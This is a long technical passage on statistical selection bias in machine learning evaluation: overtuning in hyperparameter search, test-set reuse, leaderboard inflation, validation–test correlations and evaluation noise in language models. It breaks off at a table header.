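For each of 1,000 samples of 64 examples, a program adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to lower the cross-validation error. Cross-validation divides the data into several parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the others. Averaged over the samples, the cross-validation error fell throughout the 100 steps. The true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because by then the program was adjusting the hyperparameters to accidental features of the sample.

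Cawley and Talbot also compared validation sets of different sizes. They kept the training set fixed and drew 100 random validation sets of each size. With 64 validation examples, the chosen models ranged from much too simple to much too complex. With 256, the chosen hyperparameters were closer to the best values, and far fewer models were poor.

To see whether the problem occurs on real data, they tested two versions of the method on 13 data sets. The simple version has a single hyperparameter for how quickly similarity declines with distance, while the flexible version has one for each input variable. The flexible version can copy the simple one by setting them all to the same value, so its best possible result is at least as good. But the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most data sets, while the flexible version did on only one. On the heart disease data set, the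 flexible version had the better selection score, with a squared error of 37.0 compared with 42.6, but its test error was higher, at 22.8% compared with 16.7%.

The same mechanism can distort comparisons between methods. Some researchers choose hyperparameters once, using all the data, and then estimate the error by cross-validation with those values fixed. This made the error of kernel ridge regression look lower on all 13 data sets, including by 1.19 percentage points on the breast cancer set. When Cawley and Talbot repeated the selection for every test split, three methods differed by only 0.22 points on that set. A researcher who selected hyperparameters once for one method but repeated the selection for the others could have wrongly reported that the first method was clearly better.

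### Overtuning

Selection inflation makes the reported score too high, but the chosen configuration may still be the best one. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) measures the harm to the choice itself, which it calls overtuning. At any point in a search, the current winner is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is how much worse the final winner's test score is than the best test score of any earlier winner.

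| Configuration, in the order tried | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Winner so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (default) | 88.0% | 87.0% | 1 |
| 2 | 89.5% | 89.0% | 2 |
| 3 | 89.2% | 90.0% | 2 |
| 4 | 90.1% | 88.5% | 4 |

The search selects configuration 4, but configuration 2, which led earlier, does 0.5 points better on the test data, so the overtuning is 0.5 points. Configuration 3 does best on the test data, 1.5 points better than configuration 4, so the regret is 1.5 points. Stopping early would not have found configuration 3, because it never led on validation.

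Relative overtuning divides this loss by the largest improvement over the default that any winner achieved. Here that improvement was 2 points, so relative overtuning is 0.25, meaning the search lost a quarter of its gain. If configuration 4 had scored 86.5% on the test data, the overtuning would be 2.5 points and the relative value 1.25. Schneider and colleagues call overtuning severe when the relative value is above 1, because the search then ended with a configuration worse than the default.

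A search can overtune and still be worthwhile. In one example, a search over ten configurations ends by choosing one with a test error of 22%, although the configuration that had the best validation score earlier in the search had a test error of 20%. Trying only one configuration, with a test error of 35%, would avoid overtuning but produce a much worse model.

### How often search does harm

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven public collections of hyperparameter searches, which together cover many data sets and learning methods. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, another 10% lost less than a tenth of their gains, and about 10% showed severe overtuning.

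These shares leave out the 38.5% of searches in which no winner improved the test score by more than 0.001, or 0.1 points of accuracy, because dividing by such a small gain would make the relative measure meaningless. The omitted searches include those in which no winner beat the default on test data, so 10% is not the share of all searches that did harm. Schneider and colleagues measured performance on finite test sets, so some of the smaller losses may be noise.

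The amount of overtuning varied greatly between collections. In two of them, more than half of the searches showed some overtuning, and over 15% showed severe overtuning. Three collections of neural-network searches (FCNet, LCBench and PD1) had very little. But in two other collections, which compare methods on tabular data, neural networks overtuned more than most methods based on decision trees.

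To find the causes of overtuning, Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 random searches from an earlier experiment on ten two-class tasks. Each search tried 500 configurations, using 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples for training and validation. The table shows how several changes affected the odds of overtuning (the probability that it occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't). The odds ratios come from the coefficients of their statistical model. The reference case is a linear model tuned for accuracy on 500 examples, with a single validation set of 100.

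| Change from the reference case | Odds of overtuning multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 5,000 examples | 0.53 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 0.75 |
| 5-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 0.62 |
| Neural network | 3.3 |
| CatBoost (many decision trees combined) | 5.0 |
| Tuning for log loss | 1.2 |
| Tuning for AUC | 2.1 |

Log loss penalises a model for giving a low probability to the right answer. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Both made overtuning more frequent than accuracy did, but less serious when it happened. In several of the other collections, searches that used log loss were the least affected. A likely reason is that log loss depends on how confident the model was, not just on whether its answer was right, so each example provides more information than it does with accuracy.

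The odds of overtuning rose as a search tried its first configurations, then levelled off. Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next, overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by smaller amounts. One of the two Bayesian programs tested also found configurations with clearly lower regret than random search did. Using earlier validation results can therefore help, even though it gives a search more opportunity to fit the validation set.

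### Cross-validation and new splits

Cross-validation reduces noise in the validation score by using every example for validation once. With 500 examples split into five parts, each configuration is scored on all 500 instead of 100. For a neural network, averaging over five trainings also reduces the influence of the seed. Repeating the procedure with five different splits reduces the noise further but requires 25 trainings per configuration.

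In the same analysis, the estimated coefficients add up to a regret of about 2.3 points for a neural network tuned for accuracy on 500 examples with a single validation set. Repeated cross-validation lowers the regret to 1.6 points, using 5,000 examples lowers it to 1.3, and doing both lowers it to 0.5. These figures are rough because the statistical model assumes that the effects add up. With 500 examples and a single validation set, the selected configuration's validation score was about 4.8 points higher than its test score, a gap about twice as large as the regret.

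Reshuffling, a remedy that takes less compute, draws a new split into training and validation data for every configuration. Over all the searches, it raised the odds of overtuning by 4%. It helped in one setting, a single validation set scored by AUC, where it cut the odds by 23% and the regret by 0.57 points but widened the gap between validation and test scores by 5.5 points.

A plausible explanation for this combination is that reshuffling has two effects. When all the configurations share one validation set, those that happen to suit it have an advantage throughout the search, and reshuffling removes this advantage. But it also adds separate random variation to each configuration's score, so chance raises the winning score more. Schneider and colleagues call the first effect hedging, and in this setting it evidently affected the choice of configuration more than the second did. Since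 the net effect depends on the method and the metric, reshuffling is a less dependable remedy than repeated cross-validation.

Two other remedies were disappointing. Stopping the search early reduced overtuning only slightly, perhaps because it also keeps the search from finding better configurations. An earlier study by Lévesque, which Schneider and colleagues discuss, set aside extra data for the final choice and got worse models, because less data remained for the search.

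### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Systems that try to improve themselves now routinely use a small set of examples to choose between versions. Hu and Tang studied language models from Alibaba's Qwen family that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model receives its current instructions and some of its failures, and writes four new versions. A program scores these on a set of selection examples and keeps the best one if it beats the current version, a rule Hu and Tang call greedy acceptance. Every round uses the same selection examples, as in most such systems. To measure how good each version really is, Hu and Tang test it on another 600 examples that play no part in the process.

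The first rewrite of the instructions often helped because the originals were only one sentence long. Of the later rewrites, 4% to 39% were real improvements, depending on the model and task. Most were harmful, so selecting by a noisy score is risky.

In the main experiment, whose design was fixed in advance, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher on the 16 examples used for selection than on the 600 others. With 256 selection examples, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In one setting, sorting bank customers' questions, selecting on 16 examples produced an apparent gain of 12.5 points, but real accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

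Real performance did not always suffer so much. On TREC, a question-classification task, the smaller model gained 13.7 points with 16 selection examples and 24.2 with 256. On grade-school mathematics there was little to gain, and more examples made no clear difference. The real gains from GEPA, an existing program that optimises instructions, also did not grow with the size of the validation set. With 16 validation examples, its reported improvement on TREC was 38.8 points, but the real improvement was 19.2. When Hu and Tang started it from instructions that were already good, the reported gain was 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

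The formula for the winner's lead predicts the average overstatement in the first round fairly well. With 16 examples, the gains from accepted first rewrites were overstated by 9.1 points on average, and the formula predicted 9.0. Its predictions for individual settings were much further off. In one setting, it predicted 5.9 points and the actual overstatement was 1.9.

Since most rewrites were harmful, a stricter rule for accepting them might seem an obvious improvement. Hu and Tang tried three:

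- A significance test that accepts a rewrite only if its lead would be unlikely to arise by chance. On TREC it cost 7.4 points of real gain for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one.
- A threshold based on how often rewrites had helped in earlier trial runs. With 16 examples, it ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points below to 0.1 above.
- Choosing the best rewrite on one half of the selection examples and accepting it only if it also wins on the other half. This ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance on average.

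None of them beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With so few examples, a rule strict enough to reject lucky rewrites also rejects many good ones. As a further reason, Hu and Tang suggest that greedy acceptance may already be stricter than it looks, because the current version usually owes part of its score to luck on these particular examples, and a new version has to beat that inflated score. They did not isolate this effect.

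### Test sets that survived years of reuse

Thousands of researchers have tested their networks on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, and have seen the results before designing the next network. If 20 rounds of selection can inflate a score by 13 points, one would expect this reuse to have made these standard test sets worthless by now.

In theory, reusing a test set could make its scores very inaccurate. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) summarises the standard results. If researchers fix k models before seeing any test scores, the largest error among the scores on n examples is of the order of √(log k / n). If they can use each score to design the next model, a simple strategy can raise the error to the order of √(k/n). With 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, and ignoring constant factors, these errors are 2.6 and 32 percentage points.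 *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) also finds little cause for concern with test sets of ten thousand examples or more, as long as nobody looks at the results between designs.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, as clear evidence of such damage. Kaggle randomly divides each competition's test set into a public and a private part. Participants see their public scores during the competition and can submit again. They see their private scores, which determine the winner, only at the end.

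*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 of these competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found much less overfitting. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores agreed closely over the full range of submissions. The organisers of the remaining competition confirmed peculiarities in how the test set was divided, so the two parts may not be comparable samples.

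The top 10% of submissions are a harder test because their makers had adapted most to the public scores. In the four competitions with the most submissions, public and private scores differed by at most about one point. Two of these showed a visible difference, and in one of them the private scores were higher. The differences were larger in a competition with only 90 public test examples and in another whose roughly 4,000 recordings came from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues found more small discrepancies than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, but with a test set of almost 200,000 examples, even a tiny discrepancy is statistically significant.

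In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures closely, and retested existing networks. According to Fregonara and colleagues, accuracy dropped by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% on ImageNet. Most of the drop seems to come from a distribution shift, meaning that the new images were harder despite the careful procedure, rather than from years of overfitting to the old ones. Overfitting should have made newer networks lose more, because their designers had seen more test results. Instead, as Mania and colleagues report, networks that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones.

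### Why reuse did so little damage

Mania and colleagues offer one explanation. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and found that, on average, both classifiers were right or both were wrong on 85% of images. Given their accuracies, this figure would have been only 62% if they had made their mistakes independently. By the formula for shared luck given above, the higher agreement reduces the noise in a comparison on 50,000 images from about 0.19 to 0.12 points.

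They also calculated how many models one could test on those images and still have a 95% probability that every score is within one point of the underlying accuracy. The standard calculation, for models designed without looking at the results, gives about 257,000. Accounting for the similarity gives about four times as many. Similarity is probably not the whole explanation, since even the standard figure far exceeds the number of models researchers have published.

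The number of classes may also affect overfitting. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) presents evidence that a test set is harder to overfit when it has many classes, and ImageNet has 1,000. Schneider and colleagues similarly found more overtuning on two-class tasks than on tasks with many classes.

Fregonara and colleagues tested the effect of reuse by deliberately choosing hyperparameters on the test set. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, with eight network designs for each. In every repetition, they drew new training, validation and test sets, tried 30 configurations, and compared the test score of the configuration that did best on validation with that of the one that did best on the test set. The difference between those two test scores is the regret of choosing by validation score.

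The model with the highest validation score fell short of the best test score by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.2 to 2.8 points on three small language tasks. The largest gap was on RTE, which had only 2,767 examples across its training, validation and test sets. These gaps overstate what a researcher loses, because the best test score is partly luck. When Fregonara and colleagues retested the chosen CIFAR-10 configurations on 2,000 new images, those chosen on the test set had no detectable advantage over those chosen on validation.

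Choosing on the test set hardly changed the order of the eight designs either, as long as it was done for all of them, because inflation that is about equal mostly cancels out in a comparison. The order was identical on three of the benchmarks, and on the other two a single pair of nearly equal designs swapped places. When only one design was tuned on the test set, it overtook a competitor it would otherwise have trailed in 18 of 40 cases (eight designs on each of five benchmarks).

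### Reconciling the two bodies of evidence

Overtuning studies find frequent harm while reuse studies find little, and much of this difference comes from the number of examples used. If a model is right 80% of the time, the standard deviation of its measured accuracy, √(p(1 − p)/n), is 10 points on 16 examples, 4 points on 100 and 0.4 points on 10,000. The self-improving language models used as few as 16 selection examples, and the smallest searches in the overtuning study used 100. The Kaggle competition with the most submissions had about 249,000 public test examples, which gives a standard deviation of 0.08 points at the same accuracy.

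The candidates also differ more in the reuse studies. Fregonara and colleagues' eight CIFAR-10 designs had average accuracies from 92.3% to 95.4%, while repeated runs of one design had a standard deviation of less than 0.3 points, so a ranking of such designs has a high reliability ratio. But the last few candidates in a long search, or runs that differ only in their seed, can be so similar that noise determines which one scores highest, even on a fairly large validation set.

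Finally, the studies measure different things. Roelofs and colleagues looked mainly at how well scores agreed across thousands of submissions, most of which nobody selected. Recht and colleagues' main result concerns the ranking of networks. Neither result rules out a somewhat inflated top score. Schneider and colleagues count a search as overtuned even if it loses very little. Seventy percent of the searches they counted lost less than a tenth of their gains, which is fairly close to the reassuring results from the competitions.

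The Kaggle results are therefore good evidence that a large test set stays reliable under ordinary competition among varied models. They don't show that a hundred validation examples are enough to choose among hundreds of similar configurations.

### How inflated are the leaders in 2026?

Public rankings of language models fall between these extremes. They compare many strong systems, often on only a few hundred tasks. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the top score was inflated on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked all the models on it, and measured how much higher the winner scored on the sample than on the full benchmark. They then scaled the average difference to the benchmark's full number of tasks.

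A test of the method split each benchmark in half, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. The top-ranked model's scores on the two halves differed by 2.38 points on average. The correction reduced the average difference to 0.73 points.

The estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. It was largest on an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks and smallest on WildBench, which has 988. On 12 of the 14, the results were too uncertain to separate the leader from at least one competitor.

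Xu and colleagues' main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests systems on 500 real programming problems. In a February 2026 snapshot of 173 entries, two systems tied for first place at 79.2%. They estimated that this score was inflated by 0.9 points, which gives a corrected score of 78.3%. When they resampled the tasks, each of the two leaders came first about 30% of the time, and the third-place system did so 26% of the time. Thirteen systems were too close together to rank with confidence.

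An inflation of 0.9 points is small compared with several years of progress, but it is about as large as the typical gain when a new record is set. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation. The estimate covers only luck in the sampling of tasks, and developers can inflate scores further by adapting their systems to the benchmark or training on its tasks. A larger benchmark reduces the luck, but halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks, or 2,000 instead of 500.

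## Measuring how well validation scores predict test scores

Anyone with several trained networks and two sets of examples can measure how well one set of scores predicts the other. The measurement takes five steps:

1. Fix the list of candidates before looking at any test score, and keep the failed runs on it.
2. Score every candidate on both sets.
3. Plot the pairs, with validation scores on one axis and test scores on the other. The plot will reveal whether a few failed runs produce the whole pattern.
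4. Compute a statistic that summarises the relation, with an interval for its uncertainty.
5. Report the regret of taking the validation winner, and compare it with the average loss from a random pick.

To learn whether validation scores identify good training runs, researchers need validation and test scores from the same trained networks. In *NAS-Bench-201*, Dong and Yang (2020) published results for 15,625 image classifier architectures (arrangements of operations and connections). For CIFAR-10, they trained each architecture on half of the usual training images to get a validation score, then trained it again on all of them to get a test score. The correlation between these scores can show whether validation ranks architectures well, but not whether it identifies a good run.

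A researcher who responds to a low correlation by choosing networks differently needs new test data for the final one.

### Four runs, four statistics

Tanveer, Mostajo-Radji and Wang (2026), in *A Discrete Generative Model of Neuronal Spiking Activity on Microelectrode Arrays*, trained a network to generate the electrical activity of human brain tissue. They ran the last stage of training with four seeds and measured each run by its mean reciprocal rank. The network ranks 961 possible patterns of activity and scores 1 if the right one comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. In the deployment test, the network must also use a prediction of where activity occurs.

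| Run | Validation score | Deployment score | Validation rank | Deployment rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released run | 0.21359 | 0.20351 | 2 | 4 |
| Seed 101 | 0.21254 | 0.20581 | 3 | 2 |
| Seed 202 | 0.21225 | 0.20447 | 4 | 3 |
| Seed 303 | 0.21377 | 0.20649 | 1 | 1 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line. With v for a validation score, t for a test score and a bar for an average, it is

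r = Σ(v − v̄)(t − t̄) / √(Σ(v − v̄)² × Σ(t − t̄)²)

In units of 0.00001, the four products in the numerator are −8,619, −3,682, 4,725 and 10,402, which add up to 2,826. The denominator is 30,263, so r is about 0.09.

The Spearman rank correlation uses only the order of the candidates. If d is the difference between a candidate's validation and test ranks and n is the number of candidates, the correlation equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) when there are no ties. Here the differences are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the result is 1 − 36/60, or 0.4. One very bad run can greatly change the Pearson correlation, but its effect on the Spearman correlation is limited because it can't rank lower than last.

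Directional agreement is the share of pairs of candidates that rank in the same order on the validation and test sets. It is 50% on average if the two sets of scores are unrelated. These four runs form six pairs, four of which rank in the same order on both sets.

| Statistic | Question it answers | Value for the four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Do higher validation scores go with proportionally higher test scores? | 0.09 |
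| Spearman rank correlation | How similar are the two rankings? | 0.4 |
| Directional agreement | How often is the better of two candidates on validation also better on the test? | 67% |
| Regret | How much test performance does taking the validation winner lose? | 0 |

The regret is zero because seed 303 has the highest score on both the validation and test sets. Picking a seed at random would have lost 0.0014 on average, which is small compared with the 0.0153 that this stage of training added to the score.

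Tanveer and colleagues concluded that validation scores predict deployment performance poorly across seeds. They noted that their released run did worst in deployment, and they declined to replace it with seed 303 because that would have meant choosing on test data. But validation scores alone would also have favoured seed 303. They also described seed 101 as the worst on validation, although seed 202 has the lowest validation score in their table.

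### How many runs are enough

Four runs can't support a conclusion in either direction. A standard way to get an approximate 95% interval for a Pearson correlation is to convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert both ends back. For the four runs, z is 0.094 and the margin is 1.96, so the interval for the correlation runs from −0.95 to 0.97. The data are compatible with validation scores that predict deployment almost perfectly, and with scores that rank the runs almost backwards. Even if both sets had put the four runs in exactly the same order, chance would produce that result once in 24 tries.

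The method assumes independent candidates and roughly bell-shaped scores. When the measured correlation is zero, the interval depends only on the number of runs:

| Runs | 95% interval around a correlation of zero |
|---|---|
| 4 | ±0.96 |
| 10 | ±0.63 |
| 100 | ±0.20 |
| 1,000 | ±0.06 |

Published comparisons often use ten candidates, which is enough to detect only a strong relation. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) examines ten versions of a language model's instructions for each combination of model and task. On the HoVer benchmark, the correlation between validation and test scores was 0.63 for a GPT model and −0.06 for a Qwen model, and the paper treats this as a difference between the models. The 95% confidence intervals, about 0.00 to 0.90 and −0.66 to 0.59, overlap so much that chance could easily account for the difference. Each version also had the highest validation score in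 its own search, so the ten validation scores were probably closer together than those of ordinary candidates.

### How noise lowers the correlation

Even if validation and test examples come from the same source, noise keeps the correlation below 1. Suppose each candidate's two scores share its underlying accuracy, which has variance U across the candidates. Each score also contains independent evaluation noise with variance c/n, where n is the number of examples in the set and c is a constant for the task. The two scores rise and fall together only because of the shared part, so their covariance is U. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the expected correlation:

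r = U / √((U + c/n_val) × (U + c/n_test))

This is the square root of the product of the reliability ratios on the two sets, so for sets of equal size it equals the reliability ratio.

In Jordan's runs of BERT-large on the sentence-pair task MRPC, the validation and test sets differ in size. The underlying accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.08 points, so its variance U is 4.33. The noise variance on the 1,725 test pairs was 2.24² − 2.08², or about 0.69. On the 408 validation pairs it should be 1,725/408 times as large, or 2.92. Adding U to each gives total variances of 5.02 and 7.25, so the expected correlation is 4.33/√(7.25 × 5.02), or 0.72. The same calculation gives 0.03 for BERT-base, whose runs hardly differed in quality.

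The smaller set lowers the correlation more. BERT-large's expected correlation would rise to 0.93 with an unlimited validation set, but only to 0.77 with an unlimited test set. Adding test examples also raises the correlation without improving the researcher's choice, which still depends on the same noisy validation scores. A paper that reports a correlation should therefore give the sizes of both sets.

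If the test data come from a different population than the validation data, the candidates' underlying accuracies on the two populations may be imperfectly correlated. The formula's result must then be multiplied by that correlation. A low measured value can mean that the candidates are nearly equal in accuracy, that the sets are too small, or that the populations differ, and it is impossible to tell which from that value alone.

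### The correlation belongs to a set of candidates

The formula also explains why the same validation set can produce a high correlation in one study and almost none in another. Jordan's fully trained CIFAR-10 runs had a noise variance of 0.042 on each half of the test set, or a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. The table keeps that noise fixed and changes how much the candidates differ. Its last column assumes the scores are normally distributed, so that directional agreement is ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

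| Standard deviation of underlying accuracy (points) | Expected correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.033 (Jordan's 64-pass runs) | 0.03 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 83% |
| 1.0 | 0.96 | 91% |

Seeds of one stable configuration are at the top of this table, and different architectures are usually near the bottom. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, cite a correlation of 0.031 between the two halves in Jordan's experiment. With 60,000 runs, the 95% interval is about 0.02 to 0.04. The correlation fits the 0.025 predicted from the variances better than the 0.08 implied by the lead of the top quarter of runs.

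At the other extreme, *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) compares image networks trained with different self-supervised methods, which don't need labels. Their accuracy on the standard ImageNet validation images correlated at 0.99 with their accuracy on ImageNet-v2, a newer collection of similar images, and at about 0.6 with their accuracy on sketches and other unusual images. The first result is good evidence that accuracy on the standard images can be used to rank different methods, but no evidence that it can be used to pick the best of fifty seeds of a single method.

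Removing the weaker candidates from a varied group lowers the correlation, just as starting with similar candidates does. *NATS-Bench* (2020), which extends Dong and Yang's work, reports similar rankings on validation and test data across all the architectures. It also compares rankings across three image collections, and the correlation between those rankings fell sharply when the researchers kept only the best architectures.

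Training randomness also affects the ranking of the best architectures. The researchers ranked the top 20% of architectures by one training run each, then by averages over several runs. Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings, which is twice the directional agreement minus 1, was 0.70 to 0.77 on the three collections, so about 85 to 88% of pairs were in the same order in both. Agreement with an independent set of runs would probably be lower, because the averages included the single run.

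A weak correlation among preselected candidates may therefore come from their similarity. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) checked for this. It trained networks for one pass through the data to score ways of transforming training images, then retrained selected candidates for 20 passes. The early score predicted final accuracy for some combinations of data set and network but hardly at all for others.

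The retrained candidates had been selected by their early scores, so those scores might have been too close together to show any correlation with final accuracy. To check this for CIFAR-10, the researchers compared the early scores that two different networks gave to the same 6,000 transformations. The correlation between the two networks' scores was 0.853 overall and 0.816 within the narrow range of the retrained candidates. The differences between scores in that range were therefore repeatable, and the narrow range alone does not explain why the scores failed to predict final accuracy.

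### Ten seeds and a hundred images

Le and Cao's own experiment is about certified robustness. This is the share of images for which a verifier program proves that a network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a chosen amount.

Researchers trained ten networks with different seeds on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ten more to recognise frost in images of Mars. They stopped each run once it reached a set test accuracy, which kept accuracies close together. The standard deviation of the MNIST networks' accuracy was only 0.057 points, but that of their certified robustness was as high as 28.9 points.

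Le and Cao tested whether seeds that produce more robust networks on one set of images also do so on another. They verified each network on 100 images, using several sizes of pixel change, and correlated results on the first 50 images with results on the other 50. The correlations were at least 0.97 on MNIST, but ranged from 0.31 to 0.83 on the Mars images. They describe the relation on the Mars images as weak and warn that choosing the most robust seed may not produce a better network.

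With ten seeds, the interval for the lowest Mars correlation runs from −0.40 to 0.79, which includes both no relation and a fairly strong one. That correlation is also the lowest of six from the same ten networks, so it probably understates the typical relation. The lowest MNIST correlation has an interval of 0.86 to 0.99, which doesn't overlap with the Mars interval. The experiment therefore supports a difference between the two data sets, but it doesn't show that the relation on Mars images is weak.

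Noise may explain much of the difference between the Mars and MNIST correlations. Where the Mars correlation was lowest, the networks were certified on 62.1% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points between seeds. The binomial variance p(1 − p)/n implies noise with a standard deviation of up to 4.9 points on 100 images. Subtracting this noise variance from the total, then doubling it for halves of 50 images, gives an expected correlation of about 0.19. The same calculation gives 0.92 for MNIST, where the standard deviation between seeds was 20.5 points. Both figures should be too low because the formula overstates the noise, and the measured correlations are somewhat higher, at 0.31 and 0.97.

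Le and Cao expect that more test data would do little to reduce the variation between seeds. This is plausible for MNIST, where the seeds differ far more than noise can explain. It is less convincing for the Mars images, where the same rough calculation suggests that two sets of 1,000 images each would raise the expected correlation from 0.19 to 0.83.

### Checkpoints that improve together

Validation and test scores can be highly correlated across checkpoints from one run because both improve during training, even if validation scores don't help choose among the good checkpoints. Suppose a network's underlying accuracy rises from 80% to 90% over eleven checkpoints, one point at a time, and then stays at 90% for eleven more. Validation and test scores each contain independent noise with a standard deviation of half a point. The expected correlation is 0.98 over all 22 checkpoints, but zero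 over the last eleven, which are the only ones anyone would consider using.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examines a similar problem, whether fine-tuned language models that do well on one unfamiliar test set also do well on another. The researchers scored the same checkpoints on several such sets. Models that are better at their original task tend to do better on all of them, which would make almost any two sets look related, so the researchers computed partial correlations. They predicted each score from performance on the original task, subtracted the prediction, and correlated what was left.

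When the validation and test scores come from one run, the point in training can replace performance on the original task. A straight line is a poor fit for a curve that rises and then levels off, so a smooth curve is safer. It is even simpler to compute the correlation only among checkpoints from the level part. Neighbouring checkpoints are closely related, so 200 of them contain much less information than 200 separate runs, and the intervals given above would be too narrow for checkpoints.

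A researcher who wants to know whether validation scores can distinguish a half-trained network from a finished one should leave the trend in, because the trend is the improvement that the scores need to reflect.

### Questions, responses and training

Language models add another source of noise. They usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from testing on one sample of questions rather than another. For a single model, the total variance is the sum of the variances from these two sources.

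Repeating a test on the same questions can't measure data noise, the variation in scores that comes from which questions are sampled. In Wang's example, model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. If both models always give the same answers, B will lead by two every time the test is repeated. But the number of correct answers would vary by about five from one sample of 100 questions to another, so a lead of two is weak evidence that B is better. Training with several seeds and scoring every run on the same questions doesn't measure data noise either.

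A researcher can tell the sources apart by changing one thing at a time:

| What changes | What stays fixed | What the variation contains |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled responses | Network and questions | Prediction noise |
| Training seed | Questions | Prediction noise and differences between networks, some of them specific to these questions |
| Questions | Networks | Data noise and any new prediction noise |

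The correlation between scores on separate sets of questions then shows how much of the difference between networks carries over to new questions.

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib et al., 2026) made the first of these comparisons, using a small Qwen model. It tests an earlier claim that some mathematics problems are "unlearnable", meaning that a model barely improves on them even though it occasionally solves them in training. Chakma and colleagues trained the model with five seeds and checked whether each run produced the same list of hard problems from a pool of 1,023. A problem counted as hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of its attempts. To compare two lists, they divided the number of problems on both by the number on at least one.

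With 32 responses per problem, lists from different training runs had an overlap of 0.751. Evaluating one fixed checkpoint twice, changing only the sampled responses, gave an overlap of 0.798. The disagreement (one minus the overlap) was therefore 0.249 between training runs and 0.202 from sampling alone, so sampling could reproduce about 81% of the apparent effect of the seed. With 128 responses per problem, the share was about 74%, though that comparison used only one pair of training runs.

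Disagreements between lists don't add up the way variances do, so these shares don't mean that training causes only a fifth or a quarter of the variance. The experiment kept the problems fixed, so it can't measure data noise. But without the repeated evaluation, nearly all of the disagreement would have looked like evidence that the seed changes which problems are hard for a model.

The lists become more stable with more responses, but slowly. Chakma and colleagues estimated that two evaluations of one checkpoint would overlap by 0.63 with 8 responses per problem, and that reaching 0.80 would take about 40. Before collecting the data, they predicted an overlap of 0.81 for 40 responses, and the measured overlap was 0.85. They also found that pooling responses works better than voting. A single estimate from all 128 responses gave an overlap of 0.877, while splitting them into four groups and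 listing only the problems rated hard in every group gave 0.791.

Averaging several responses per question is often the easiest way to improve a comparison between models. Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise when models are compared question by question. His example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them. Two models tested on separate samples of that size would have to differ by 11 points to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. Testing them on the same problems lowers the required difference to 8 points, and also averaging many responses per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

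### Signal and noise in benchmarks

Developers of large language models can rarely afford dozens of full training runs, so they often train small models on different data, compare them on a benchmark, and train a large model on the data that produced the best small one. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict, with little computation, which benchmarks make this comparison reliable. They evaluated 465 language models on 30 benchmarks according to their introduction, but 375 models according to their abstract.

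They define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar amounts of compute, divided by the group's average score. Noise is the standard deviation of the scores of a run's last few checkpoints, divided by their average. The signal-to-noise ratio is signal divided by noise.

Using late checkpoints avoids repeated training. To test this shortcut, Heineman and colleagues trained models with a billion weights each, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between late checkpoints also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order.

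Their main test used models trained on 25 collections of text. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the two ranked in the same order with small models, of 60 to 750 million weights, as with models of a billion weights. This is directional agreement, which they call decision accuracy. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but the ratio of signal to noise did, with a correlation of 0.79 and an R² of 0.63.

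The ratio also helped them improve benchmarks. They measured bits per byte instead of counting correct answers. Bits per byte is lower when a model gives the right answer a higher probability. The table shows the effect on six benchmarks. Its ratios are for the billion-weight models, and its agreement figures compare models of 150 million and a billion weights.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Agreement, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Agreement, bits per byte |
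|---|---|---|---|---|
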